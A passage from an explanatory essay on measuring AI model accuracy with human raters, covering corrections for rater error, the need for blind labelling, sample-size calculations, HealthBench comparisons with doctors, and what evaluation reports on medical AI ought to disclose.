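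Converting agreement into accuracy requires the earlier correction for rater error. If blind raters are known to be right 80% of the time, 62% agreement becomes 70% accuracy, and the margin widens from about 4 points to 7. The result depends on the raters' accuracy, which has to be measured on items with trustworthy answers. If the developer mistakenly believed the raters were right only 75% of the time, the result would be 74%.

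The correction also depends on conditional independence, which blinding can't guarantee. In the earlier example of shared difficulty, where blind agreement was 70%, the correction would put the model's accuracy at 83%. The blind score is still a valid measure of agreement with blind raters, but without conditional independence the correction can't reliably convert that agreement into accuracy.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for choosing the size of the trusted sample in advance. Reducing the margin of error on the 62% estimate to 2 points would take about 2,300 blind labels, or slightly fewer if the old labels are also used. Comparing two models takes more labels than scoring one. With 500 blind labels, the estimated gap between two unrelated models that each score 70% has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so a false lead of 12.6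 points would be detectable but one of 3 points would not.

The items people label have to be a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume that earlier answers don't influence which items people label next. The paper extends the method to rankings in which the evaluator picks the next pair of models based on earlier results. A developer who relabels whatever looks suspicious and then applies the simple formula will get a biased score.

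### When the model is better than the raters

Some developers will object that blind labels are worse. If a model outperforms its labelers, hiding its answers from them discards the best information available.

Results from OpenAI's medical benchmark, HealthBench, lend this objection some support. OpenAI and 262 doctors created the benchmark's 5,000 medical conversations and the criteria for a good reply. OpenAI also had doctors write replies, some unaided and some with drafts from its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that unaided doctors scored lowest, and that doctors improved on drafts from the September 2024 models. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors without human editing, and doctors could no longer improve the models' drafts.

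Its 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, gave doctors unlimited time and internet access. Their replies scored 43.7 points, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model in OpenAI's product for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. About a third of the conversations came from doctors trying to find the models' weaknesses, which if anything should have favoured the doctors.

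These results show that models write better replies than doctors by the benchmarks' criteria, but they don't measure how well doctors judge replies, which is a rater's job. OpenAI points out that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, and someone who writes a brief reply may still recognise a dangerous dose in a long one. On the original HealthBench, GPT-4.1 was both the grader and one of the models that beat the doctors, although its grades agreed with doctors' grades about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

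If the model really is more accurate than its raters, as the objection holds, accuracy usually matters more than independence for training data. A developer who has a separate blind test set can reasonably accept less independent labels in return for faster work and a gain in accuracy like the earlier one, from 80% to 83% with a model that is right 90% of the time. The gain may be small, though. The veterinary AI that Fogliato and colleagues tested was right on 94% of findings, but the radiologists who saw its opinion first reached only 91%, one point more than those who judged first. The radiologists who saw the AI's opinion first followed it more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

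Training labels need extra caution when they are meant to correct the same model's mistakes. Contaminated labels expose fewer of those mistakes, so they are worse for this purpose than independent labels, even when they are more accurate overall. Preference data for RLHF also need extra caution, because labels that always favour one style of reply build that preference into the reward.

For test data, independence matters more, because a developer can correct for a known rate of human error but not for an unknown amount of copying. Correcting the 90% model's blind score for the raters' errors recovers its true accuracy, with a margin of error of about 6 points for 500 labels. The same correction turns its contaminated score of 81.8% into an impossible accuracy of 103%.

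A blind test needs more labels when raters are less accurate. If they are right only 60% of the time, the same margin of 6 points takes about 5,700 labels instead of 500. If they do no better than chance, no number of labels is enough. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only the answer performed close to chance.

Blind raters can still have help, as long as they stay blind to the model under evaluation. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority label is right 94% of the time, which is better than the 90% model. Raters can have more time, reference books or quoted evidence without a verdict, which helped the raters in Jain and colleagues' first round. They can also have help from an unrelated model, but this requires trusting that its mistakes are different.

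If people still do no better than chance with these measures, their labels can't be used to measure the model's accuracy. Showing them the model's answers would make their labels look better only because they would be copying those answers. The developer would then need an automatic check or an outcome that arrives later, such as whether the patient recovered.

### What to report

Readers can judge a design only if the developer describes it. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the STARD checklist to medical AI, adding or changing 18 items with the help of more than 240 people. The new version keeps the STARD item on whether assessors could see the index test's results, as shown in a completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence)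 checklist*. It also covers the reference standard, including enough detail for others to repeat it, the reason for choosing it, and the time between it and the index test. New items cover who annotated the data, what experience they had, how they did the annotation, and whether the model's outputs remain available for audit.

*Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a guideline for orthopaedic research, has the same item on blinding and gives review bias as the reason. Blinding can take little effort. In *AUDIT-AI*, a planned study of software that detects AI-written text, raters classify papers by geography before the detectors score them, so they have no scores to see.

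Authors can comply with these guidelines and still have contaminated labels, since they only have to disclose what the assessors saw. Nor does the STARD-AI checklist have an item on whether raters saw an earlier version of the same model, or on which judgement counted if they gave two. For human-labelled AI data, a short report could cover the following:

- Which models' outputs the raters could see before they labelled, including earlier versions and helpers, and in what form (a label, a score, an explanation or a draft).
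- Who the raters were, whether they had previously worked with the model's suggestions, and what the developer did to discourage them from using chatbots.
- Whether raters recorded a judgement before seeing any output, and which judgement the score uses.
- When the developer fixed the categories, the instructions and any reference answers, and whether the people who wrote them had read the model's outputs.
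- How the developer chose the items and any labels for re-checking, and how many of the re-checked labels were ones with which the model agreed.
- The model's score against blind labels, with the number of labels and the margin of error, next to its score on the full set.
- The raters' own accuracy and how the developer measured it, if the score includes a correction for their errors.
- Whether the first labels, the final labels and the outputs shown to raters are available for others to check.
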